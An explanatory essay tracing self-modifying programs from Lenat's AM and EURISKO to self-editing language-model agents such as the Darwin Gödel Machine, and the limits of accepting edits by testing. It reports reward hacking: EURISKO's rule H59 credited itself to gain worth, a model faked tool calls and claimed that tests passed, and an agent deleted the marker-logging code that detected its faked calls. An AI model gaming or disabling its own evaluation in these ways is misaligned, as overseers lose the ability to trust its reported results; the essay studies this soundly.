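An operation called CANONIZE then looked for a function f such that x and y have the same length exactly when f(x) and f(y) are equal. The function it found replaces every item with the symbol T, so (A B C) and (A D C) both become (T T T). Lenat named these rows of T's "numbers". Joining (T T) to (T T T) gives (T T T T T), which represents 2 + 3 = 5.

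### How AM chose what to pursue

AM could make far more edits than it had time to explore, so it kept a list of tasks in order of priority. Each task came with one or more reasons, and each reason had a rating R between 0 and 1,000. The formula was:

```
priority = √(sum of R²) / 1000, or 1 if that is smaller
           × (0.2 × worth of action + 0.3 × worth of slot + 0.5 × worth of concept)
```

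In one of Lenat's examples, the task is to check the examples of prime numbers. Its four reasons are rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, which makes the first factor 0.648. The action, slot and concept have worths of 100, 700 and 800, which makes the second factor 630. Multiplying the two factors gives a priority of 408. AM worked on the task with the highest priority unless the user chose another. The time limit in seconds was about a tenth of the priority, or 41 seconds for this task. Lenat had made up the formula as a first guess, and he concluded that its exact form didn't matter as long as better reasons and worthier concepts raised the priority.

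Other rules created concepts from patterns in the examples. One rule had the program find a function's extreme outputs and propose studying the inputs that produced them. For the function that lists a number's divisors, the extreme outputs are very small sets, and the numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes. The same rule produced the concept of sets with nothing in common when applied to the intersection of two sets.

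AM ran a new function on some examples and looked for patterns, so it didn't have to determine what the function does on every possible input. It conjectured, for instance, that every number has only one factorisation into primes, but it couldn't prove anything. AM rediscovered a good deal of elementary number theory, though Lenat reports that it found nothing on its own that was new to mathematicians.

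### Why the edits worked on mathematics

At first, a large share of AM's edits produced useful results. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), attributed this largely to Lisp. McCarthy had based the language on recursive functions, so many mathematical ideas have very short definitions in it, and a small change to one definition often produces the definition of another useful idea.

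The advantage faded as AM built new concepts out of old ones. Its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same edits rarely produced anything useful. Lenat concluded that AM had been exploring short Lisp functions rather than mathematics, which made its success look "much more like a fluke".

Lenat had hoped to solve this by having the rules improve one another, since a rule was also a piece of Lisp. But edits to useful rules "almost always produced useless (often worse than useless) new rules". Each rule had an IF part and a THEN part, and some of these parts were over a page long. When one line changed, the rest of the page still relied on the old version.

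A rule's text may also omit the reason the rule works. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives three rules for cleaning up chemical spills, which recommend lime for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out, a program could replace "lime" with "lye" in all three. The new rules for acetic and hydrochloric acid work, because lye also neutralises acid. The new rule for sulphuric acid fails, because the original relied on lime forming an insoluble compound that settles out, and the compound formed with lye stays dissolved. The three original rules have the same form, so a program can't determine from their text alone which one will fail after the substitution.

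Even deleting a condition, the edit that led AM to numbers, is unreliable in ordinary code, where one condition may prevent a division by zero in the next. EURISKO eventually produced a rule stating that "and" sometimes means "do in sequence", and that removing a condition is likely to work only where the order doesn't matter.

### EURISKO's smaller slots

Lenat's remedy was to change how EURISKO stored its rules. He looked for code that many rules had in common and gave it a slot of its own. Many rules ended by printing a message, for example, so he moved those commands out of the THEN parts into a new slot called ThenFinallyPrint. After many such changes, no general IF or THEN slot remained. A rule now had slots such as these:

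| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| IfPotentiallyRelevant | A quick test of whether the rule might apply |
| IfTrulyRelevant | A slower test of whether it does apply |
| ThenDefineNewConcepts | Commands that create new concepts and fill in their first slots |
| ThenFinallyPrint | A message for the user |

The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and Lenat reports that the old edits again produced a high percentage of useful rules. The editor also had new information about each piece. Code in ThenDefineNewConcepts, for instance, had a standard format, a known purpose and a typical running time of about 10 seconds per concept. EURISKO could detect some bad edits by timing the resulting rules. If a new rule's quick test took longer than its slow one, something was wrong, and this happened many times.

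The slots replaced part of the reasoning about semantics that EURISKO would otherwise have needed to change its rules. Lenat designed them by working out which parts of a rule could vary separately, so the program could make sensible changes within those limits without any record of his reasons. This took about six years of experiments, and the work continued after he had a good set of slots. EURISKO needed a new kind of slot for about every seven rules it found, and it proposed some of these itself.

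Some edits still failed. EURISKO tried to generalise one successful rule, H12, by changing "and" to "or" in its quick test. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it, wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, and kept records of how well they worked. One surviving rule forbids replacing "and" with "or" in an If slot.

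### What EURISKO found

In mathematics, EURISKO ran for 500 hours and considered about a thousand new concepts. It rated 200 of them (about 20%) as interesting, and people who inspected them later agreed. The 200 included 11 valuable new rules and 7 useful kinds of slot, though none of the rules was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. When EURISKO designed three-dimensional computer chips, only about one plausible candidate in 500 (0.2%) was interesting. Such a low rate is acceptable if a simulation can test each candidate quickly, and Lenat listed the ability to run experiments among the conditions for automated discovery.

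EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat gave it a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO varied the designs, simulated battles between fleets and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. One of these rules was to make nearly extreme choices. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, with heavy armour and many small weapons. It won the 1981 US national tournament. The organisers then changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982.

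Small edits suit this game well. A ship is essentially a list of about 50 values for armour, speed, weapons and so on, so changing one value usually still produces a ship, and the rules determine whether it is legal. A simulated battle then gives a clear result. But the battles measured success under the game's rules, and EURISKO found loopholes in them. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship.

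Lenat's involvement also makes the victories weaker evidence of unaided self-improvement. During the 1,300 hours of computing, he reviewed the results about every 12 hours, removed rules he considered wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

### Edits to EURISKO's own code

Lenat also gave EURISKO descriptions of 200 common Lisp functions and about half of its own functions, so that it could improve its own program. Two of the Lisp functions test for equality: `EQUAL` checks whether two values have the same contents, while the faster `EQ` checks whether they are the same object in memory. Two separate copies of the list (1 2) are `EQUAL` but not `EQ`. EURISKO found that whenever `EQ` returns true, `EQUAL` does too, and tried replacing `EQUAL` with `EQ` in its own code. Most of these replacements were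 "downright bugs", although a few were improvements.

EURISKO did worse with the code that controlled what it worked on next. Lenat had stored this code as concepts so that EURISKO could change it, but he reported in 1983 that changing it "has always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. He wrote that large programs have thousands of interdependent parts, so a random change usually causes an error. EURISKO succeeded at programming only when it changed functions that Lenat had already divided into slots.

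Some edits exploited the way EURISKO measured success. One of its first new rules, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could edit ordinary code too, so safeguards written there wouldn't have been reliable, and Lenat put a small part of the program where the rules couldn't change it. The slots had made edits more likely to produce working rules, but a working rule could still do something Lenat didn't want.

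### Keeping form and meaning matched

A language that suits a program's first concepts may not suit the concepts the program builds from them. For this reason Ken Haase, who reimplemented much of Lenat's design at MIT in a program called Cyrano, considered Lenat and Brown's explanation correct but incomplete. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) uses the word "tightness" for the match between syntax and meaning that makes small edits useful, and argues that each new concept has to preserve it. An exhaustive search would have found both multiplication, which was only one edit away from AM's starting concepts, and the list of divisors, which was only five edits away. In Haase's view, AM's more significant achievement was to define concepts such as number, which guided its later search.

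CANONIZE shows how the match can fail. It recognised only a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering, deleting or replacing items. These were enough to turn lists into rows of T's, but those rows had no internal differences for CANONIZE to work on. AM never used it successfully again.

Haase proposed instead to store each number as an explicit class, such as the class of all lists with five items. The same operation could then group these classes further, for example into odd and even numbers. This was still a plan in 1987, so it shows how a designer might preserve the match but not that the method works for long.

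### How much the reports establish

In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna argued in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* that AM performed impressively, but that the published accounts left its techniques too obscure for other researchers to build on. There are signs of this in Lenat's thesis, where he warns that he condensed some rules and that the Lisp versions were less neat.

Lenat and Brown replied in the same volume of the journal, attributing AM's success to its representation as well as its rules. This plausibly explains why the hit rate rose and fell, and it fits what happened when Lenat divided EURISKO's rules into slots. But Lenat made many other changes to EURISKO over those years, and he didn't report an experiment that changed only the size of the slots.

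The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had followed it up with studies of why it succeeded and failed. That is a little harsh, since Lenat and Haase both tried to find out. Haase's first version of Cyrano, which copied most of EURISKO's control structure and representation, reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. This is independent support for AM, but the figures for EURISKO's rules and slots come almost entirely from Lenat.

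## Self-edits accepted by testing: language-model agents

Most of EURISKO's edits to ordinary code introduced bugs. Language models edit code much better because they have learned from a great deal of working code and can change several parts of a program together so that they still work together. Since 2025, researchers have built agents with these models that rewrite their own code and score each new version by how many programming tasks it solves.

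The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the original Gödel machine's aim of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the requirement for proofs, which they consider impossible in practice for most changes.

### Choose, edit, test, archive

The agent is a Python program wrapped around a language model. This surrounding code and its prompts are the scaffold. At the start, the scaffold offers the model two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one, and repeats five steps:

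1. It chooses a parent from the archive, partly at random.
2. A separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log on a task that it failed, along with the results of hidden tests. It proposes one improvement, which must be useful beyond that task, and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code.
4. The system runs the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to 200.
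5. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

In step 1, each agent's chance of selection is proportional to a weight:

```
weight = 1 / (1 + e^(-10 × (score - 0.5)))  ×  1 / (1 + number of working children)
```

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker one. This gives versions with few children a chance to produce better ones.

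After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a second run, the score on the full Polyglot benchmark, which has tasks in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run lasted about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The successful edits were the kind a human developer might make. Many later agents descend from one of these edits, which gave the editing tool a command that replaces one exact piece of text with another. The command makes no change if the old text is missing or occurs more than once, so it works like a more cautious version of McCarthy's `subst`. Later versions make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best.

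All these edits are to the scaffold. The language model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, stay fixed. The agents also can't change the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the tests, which belong to an outer loop. Zhang and colleagues kept this loop fixed to save computation, but this also protects the scores, much as Lenat protected part of EURISKO from its own rules. The original Gödel machine could have rewritten all of these parts.

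To find out which parts of the design mattered, the team ran versions without them:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive clearly matters, because without one a single bad edit handicaps everything that follows. The gaps of about 10 points are weaker evidence, because the SWE-bench figures come from one run of each version. The 50.0% is probably a slight overestimate, since it is the highest of many noisy measurements. A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

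Still, some of the improvement is real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, against 14.2% for the first agent. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, against 19.0% for the first agent with the same model. The agent that evolved on Polyglot beat the first agent by only about one percentage point when the team replaced o3-mini with either of two Claude models. Some of its edits may have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't have.

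### Whether an edit repairs the failure behind it

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, October 2026) used the system's public logs to test whether step 2 diagnoses a failure that step 3 then fixes. The test is possible because the system usually draws the failed task at random from all of the parent's failures. If the draw did not influence the edit, the new agent would solve the drawn task as often, on average, as it solves the parent's other failed tasks.

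Across 145 edits, the new agent solved the failed task that had prompted the edit 8.3% of the time and the other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from -8.2 to +2.0 points, so there is no sign that the edits targeted the failures that prompted them. The test had about a 96% chance of detecting a 10-point advantage, but it could have missed a small one. The lack of targeting may be because o1 has to propose something general and the agent that carries out the proposal never sees the failed task. Early in one run, o1 responded to three different failures with the same proposal, an editing tool that could change a range of lines.

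Most edits also did little for the overall score. In the SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 others. The score rose by 1.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

Selection could still have produced the rise to 50% if the edits had no direction. Rong He simulated the archive with edits that varied as much as the real ones, some helping and some harming, but had an average effect of exactly zero. The median best score was 51% with the archive and 24% without it, compared with 23% in the real run without an archive. The simulation took its settings from the same logs, so it shows that undirected edits plus selection would have been enough, though the real edits may have had some direction. It also casts doubt on the 11-point difference in the table between the full system and the version in which the first agent made every edit. The middle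 90% of simulated runs ended between 37% and 65% for the full system and between 31% and 59% for the other version, so one run of each could easily differ by 11 points through luck.

Self-editing did produce working agents more often. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when each agent edited itself, compared with 33% when the first agent made every edit. The first agent's success rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, as the code it had to edit became less like its own. A higher success rate leaves more working agents to select from, even if the average edit is no better.

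An edit can help without targeting a particular failure. Suppose all of an agent's failures come from an editing tool that damages long files. Repairing the tool helps equally with every failed task, so the drawn task improves no more than the others, even though the edit is excellent. The result therefore doesn't mean that the edits were useless or that o1's diagnoses were wrong.

In other settings, feedback clearly steered the edit. Rong He had small models revise their own written instructions after seeing a question they had got wrong and the right answer. Qwen3-4B was 20 percentage points more likely to correct its answer to a question after seeing that question than after seeing another failure of the same kind (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini the gain was 7 points, which could be due to chance.

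Correcting the answer to one question didn't always make the model more accurate overall. In an earlier experiment, Qwen's revisions had a 52% success rate on the question it had seen and 27% on its other failures, but accuracy on all 180 questions fell by 19 points on average. Many revisions had rewritten a line that kept the reasoning short and set the answer format, and it wasn't clear from the line's wording how much depended on it. More than half of the newly wrong answers were cut off, were in the wrong format, or lacked a final answer line.

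The models could also misread the cause of a failure. One version of the instructions contained a planted rule to write counts in words, so the model answered "five" where the marking required "5". In 6 of 12 revisions prompted by such failures, the model concluded that it hadn't followed the rule, when it had. None of the 12 revisions stopped the rule from causing failures.

### Better evidence and earlier guesses

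Later systems are designed to waste fewer edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by their own results and those of all their descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this rule and gives the editor more evidence. The editor can compare one agent's logs on two tasks, or two agents' logs on the same task, which one of the agents may have solved.

Both systems began with an agent that solved 68.3% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The Huxley version reached 73.3% and the Mendel version 78.3%, a difference of three tasks that could easily be luck. The starting agent already scored above the 50.0% that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached on its own sample of tasks, largely because it used a newer language model.

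The gap was wider on Polyglot, where the two systems went from 50.8% to 77.9% and 93.2%. The resulting agents were also tested on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The starting agent scored 16.7% there, the Huxley agent 13.3% and the Mendel agent 26.7%. Comparing logs therefore seems to help, but a language model still writes each edit, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that good evidence doesn't guarantee a correct edit.

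All of these systems have to run a new agent to find out whether its edit helped. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tried to predict this from the text of the edit. They generated 96 edits to a simple scaffold and tested each resulting agent four times on 16 tasks. They then used software to turn the text of each edit into eight numbers, and fitted a linear formula to predict the new agent's score from these numbers and the parent's score.

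For edits not used to fit the formula, the rank correlation between predicted and measured scores was between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. The formula therefore separates good edits from bad ones slightly better than chance, and part of that may come from using the parent's score as an input. Eight numbers are a crude summary of an edit, and a language model that read the whole edit might do better.

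Even a weak guess can help choose which edit to test. In a search with GPT-4o, the formula picked one of eight proposed edits at each of 24 steps. The final agent solved 87.0% of held-out tasks from HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, compared with 81.2% with no edits and 84.2% after a search guided only by the parent's score. The Huxley-Gödel rule reached 85.1% with the same number of test runs, but the 95% interval for the formula's lead, -0.9 to 4.7 points, includes zero. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 the two methods were about level, at 86.6% and 86.5%. Nearly three quarters of the test runs were used to score the 96 practice edits, so the method still needs a lot of testing.

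### Edits that pass and still do harm

A self-editing system will also find ways to raise its score that its designers didn't intend. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool, then reported that all the tests had passed. Zhang's team used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this. The scaffold logged markers whenever a tool really ran. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model had made up a tool call, and the agent lost points.

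One agent soon got a perfect score of 2.0 by deleting the code that logged the markers, against its instructions. The detector then had nothing to find, even if the agent still invented tool calls. EURISKO's rule H59 had gained its high worth by a similar trick. The team hid the scoring code from the agents during editing, and found that such tricks were more common when the agents could see it. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating.

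An edit can also be harmless when it passes its tests and become harmful later, although nobody changes the code again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, describe a program that must check a user's permission before each protected action. A language model makes it cheaper to run:

```
original:   before every action, ask the service whether the user has permission

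optimised:  ask once and remember the answer;
            ask again only when the user's token has a new version number
```

The two programs behave the same as long as every permission change also changes the version number. Then the service introduces delegated permission, where one user's rights depend on a grant held by someone else. If that grant ends, the version number stays the same, and the optimised program keeps using the old result. The original still works because it checks permissions every time. The optimisation relied on an assumption that had been true until then, and no test covered the exception because it didn't exist yet.

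The team had three models optimise such programs for four generations, with a full set of tests at each stage, and then introduced a change of this kind. After the change, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised carried out unauthorised actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to miss permitted work. Qwen3 Coder's programs and all the originals stayed correct.

In most cases a correct replacement was easy to write, but the system didn't always use it. The researchers ran 48 searches with components from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system. In 22 of them, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because of its old test scores, even though the archive contained a correct one. Retesting the archive under the new rules led the system to choose a program that passed the main tests in all 48 searches. Further tests with new combinations of events still found three unsafe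 programs.

Unsafe programs also survived when the current program and all the proposed replacements failed their tests and the system kept the current program anyway. A system can instead return to an older version that passes the current tests, or pause if there is none. The starting point for repairs mattered too. After six more generations of editing, 14 of 42 faulty programs were still unsafe when the editor worked on the faulty code, but only one was when it worked on the original.

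The programs could still improve under these precautions. Those under full testing ended up correct and cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of the tests. However, the tasks were small and artificial, and the team had reliable tests and an exact statement of which actions were permitted. The experiments show how a safe edit can become unsafe and stay in use, but not how often this happens in real software.

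### What a run of passes can show

An agent that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes n independent tests with probability (1 - p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that is about 5%, so after 3,000 passes without a failure we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The bound is roughly 3/n, so 60 passes give a bound of about 5%, and showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million passes. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could fail ten times a day.

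The bound holds only for inputs like those tested. Tests passed before the service introduced delegated permission, however many there were, would not have shown how the program handled it. The earlier function that fails only when x = 2y and x > y + 10 would almost certainly pass 3,000 tests on random 32-bit inputs, and the bound would be correct because such inputs rarely cause failures. But an attacker could make the function fail every time by choosing x = 22 and y = 11.

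The bound also fails if the system uses the same tests to choose among many versions. A version that fails on 5% of inputs has a 4.6% chance of passing 60 independent tests. If a system produces 100 such versions, on average four or five will pass all 60, and the system will pick one of those.

Small risks add up over repeated edits. If each accepted edit has a 1% chance of containing a hidden fault, and the edits are independent, the probability that 100 edits contain at least one is 1 - 0.99^100, or 63%. To keep that figure below 5%, the risk per edit would have to be about 0.05%. Real edits aren't independent. A later edit may remove an earlier fault, or build on it and make it harder to remove.

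Tests are also poor at confirming small improvements. If an edit changes the outcome on 13 of every 58 tasks, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and its true benefit is one percentage point, it takes about 9,000 tasks for that benefit to equal two standard errors. The system had at most 200 tasks, which was enough to detect a large improvement or a version that no longer worked, but for an ordinary edit the measured change was mostly noise.

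### The comparison with human engineers

One reply is that human engineers also rely on tests rather than proofs. Hardly anyone proves a web server correct before updating it. Engineers test the new version, release it to a few users, watch for errors and restore the old version if needed. This has produced a great deal of useful software, so progress clearly doesn't require a proof.

Language models now do much of this work. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

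Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. People also supervise the work, so it is not an example of a system that approves its own edits. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace, even though Claude writes most of its code. One likely reason is that deciding what to build and finding out whether it works are also slow. The share of merged code does not measure either of these steps.

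The comparison with human engineers is therefore fair, but it supports testing alongside engineers' other practices. A reviewer can ask why a change is safe, and the author can often give a reason that covers inputs nobody tested. A reviewer who knew that delegated permission was planned could have objected to the remembered answer before any test existed. Engineers also usually keep the tests and the error logs apart from the code under test. The agent that deleted the markers changed the evidence the system used to judge it, which a web server with an ordinary bug rarely does.

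People also tolerate many faults in the code they write. The overflow in Java's binary search lasted about nine years, which was acceptable because it did limited harm and a programmer could fix it once someone noticed. Testing is a reasonable basis for accepting self-edits under the same conditions: a person or program outside the edited code can detect the fault, an older version still works, and the harm in the meantime is bearable.

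### Weights as data

An agent's scaffold is at least readable. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), changes to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model's weights, but weight changes can make a gain last across many tasks.

Weights are easy to handle as data because they are a long list of numbers. A program can copy the list, add 0.01 to any entry or average two lists of the same length. Almost every list of the right length gives a network that runs. A bad change to a weight alters the outputs without producing an error message, whereas replacing `+` with `banana` breaks a Lisp program at once.

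A tiny network with one input x shows how little the numbers reveal about behaviour:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, x - 1)
output = a - b
```

The output is 0 for negative x, x between 0 and 1, and 1 for larger x. Doubling the weight on x in the first line and halving the weight on a in the last leaves every output the same. Changing only the weight on b, from -1 to -2, leaves the outputs up to x = 1 the same but lowers the output at x = 3 from 1 to -1. Tests that only use inputs between 0 and 1 would miss this difference.

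With so few weights, a person can work out that the network limits x to the range from 0 to 1. A large language model has billions of weights, with no names, comments or division into functions with a stated purpose. One weight can affect many unrelated outputs. Training calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error on some examples, then moves it slightly that way. The calculation doesn't require a description of what any weight is for, so none exists afterwards. Engineers can read the changes between two versions of a scaffold line by line, but comparing two sets of weights gives them a list of billions of small numbers.

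One pass through a network takes a fixed number of operations and always finishes, so the halting problem isn't the obstacle here. In principle, a computer could check every input up to a given length, but with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10^500 texts of 100 tokens, which is too many to check in practice.

Methods that work on ordinary programs are also much less effective on neural networks. For x between 0 and 3, an interval analysis of the tiny network puts a in [0, 3] and b in [0, 2], so it puts the output in [-2, 3], although the true range is [0, 1]. The analysis treats a and b as unrelated, as it did with the two factors of x*x, and in a deep network such errors can grow from layer to layer. A proof needs a specification, and nobody has a precise one for "answers questions helpfully". Probes can recover some information from inside a network, but they did poorly at recovering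 the values of variables in ordinary Python.

The effect of a scaffold edit, such as a new line in a prompt, also depends on the model's weights, so a person can read the whole edit and still have to run the agent to find out what it does. This dependence is why the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot added over 16 points with o3-mini but about one with the Claude models.

Zhang's team suggests that future versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite their own training scripts and so produce new weights. Such a script may be only a few hundred lines long, and a reviewer could check that it does what it appears to do. But the reviewer would still have to judge the resulting model almost entirely by tests.
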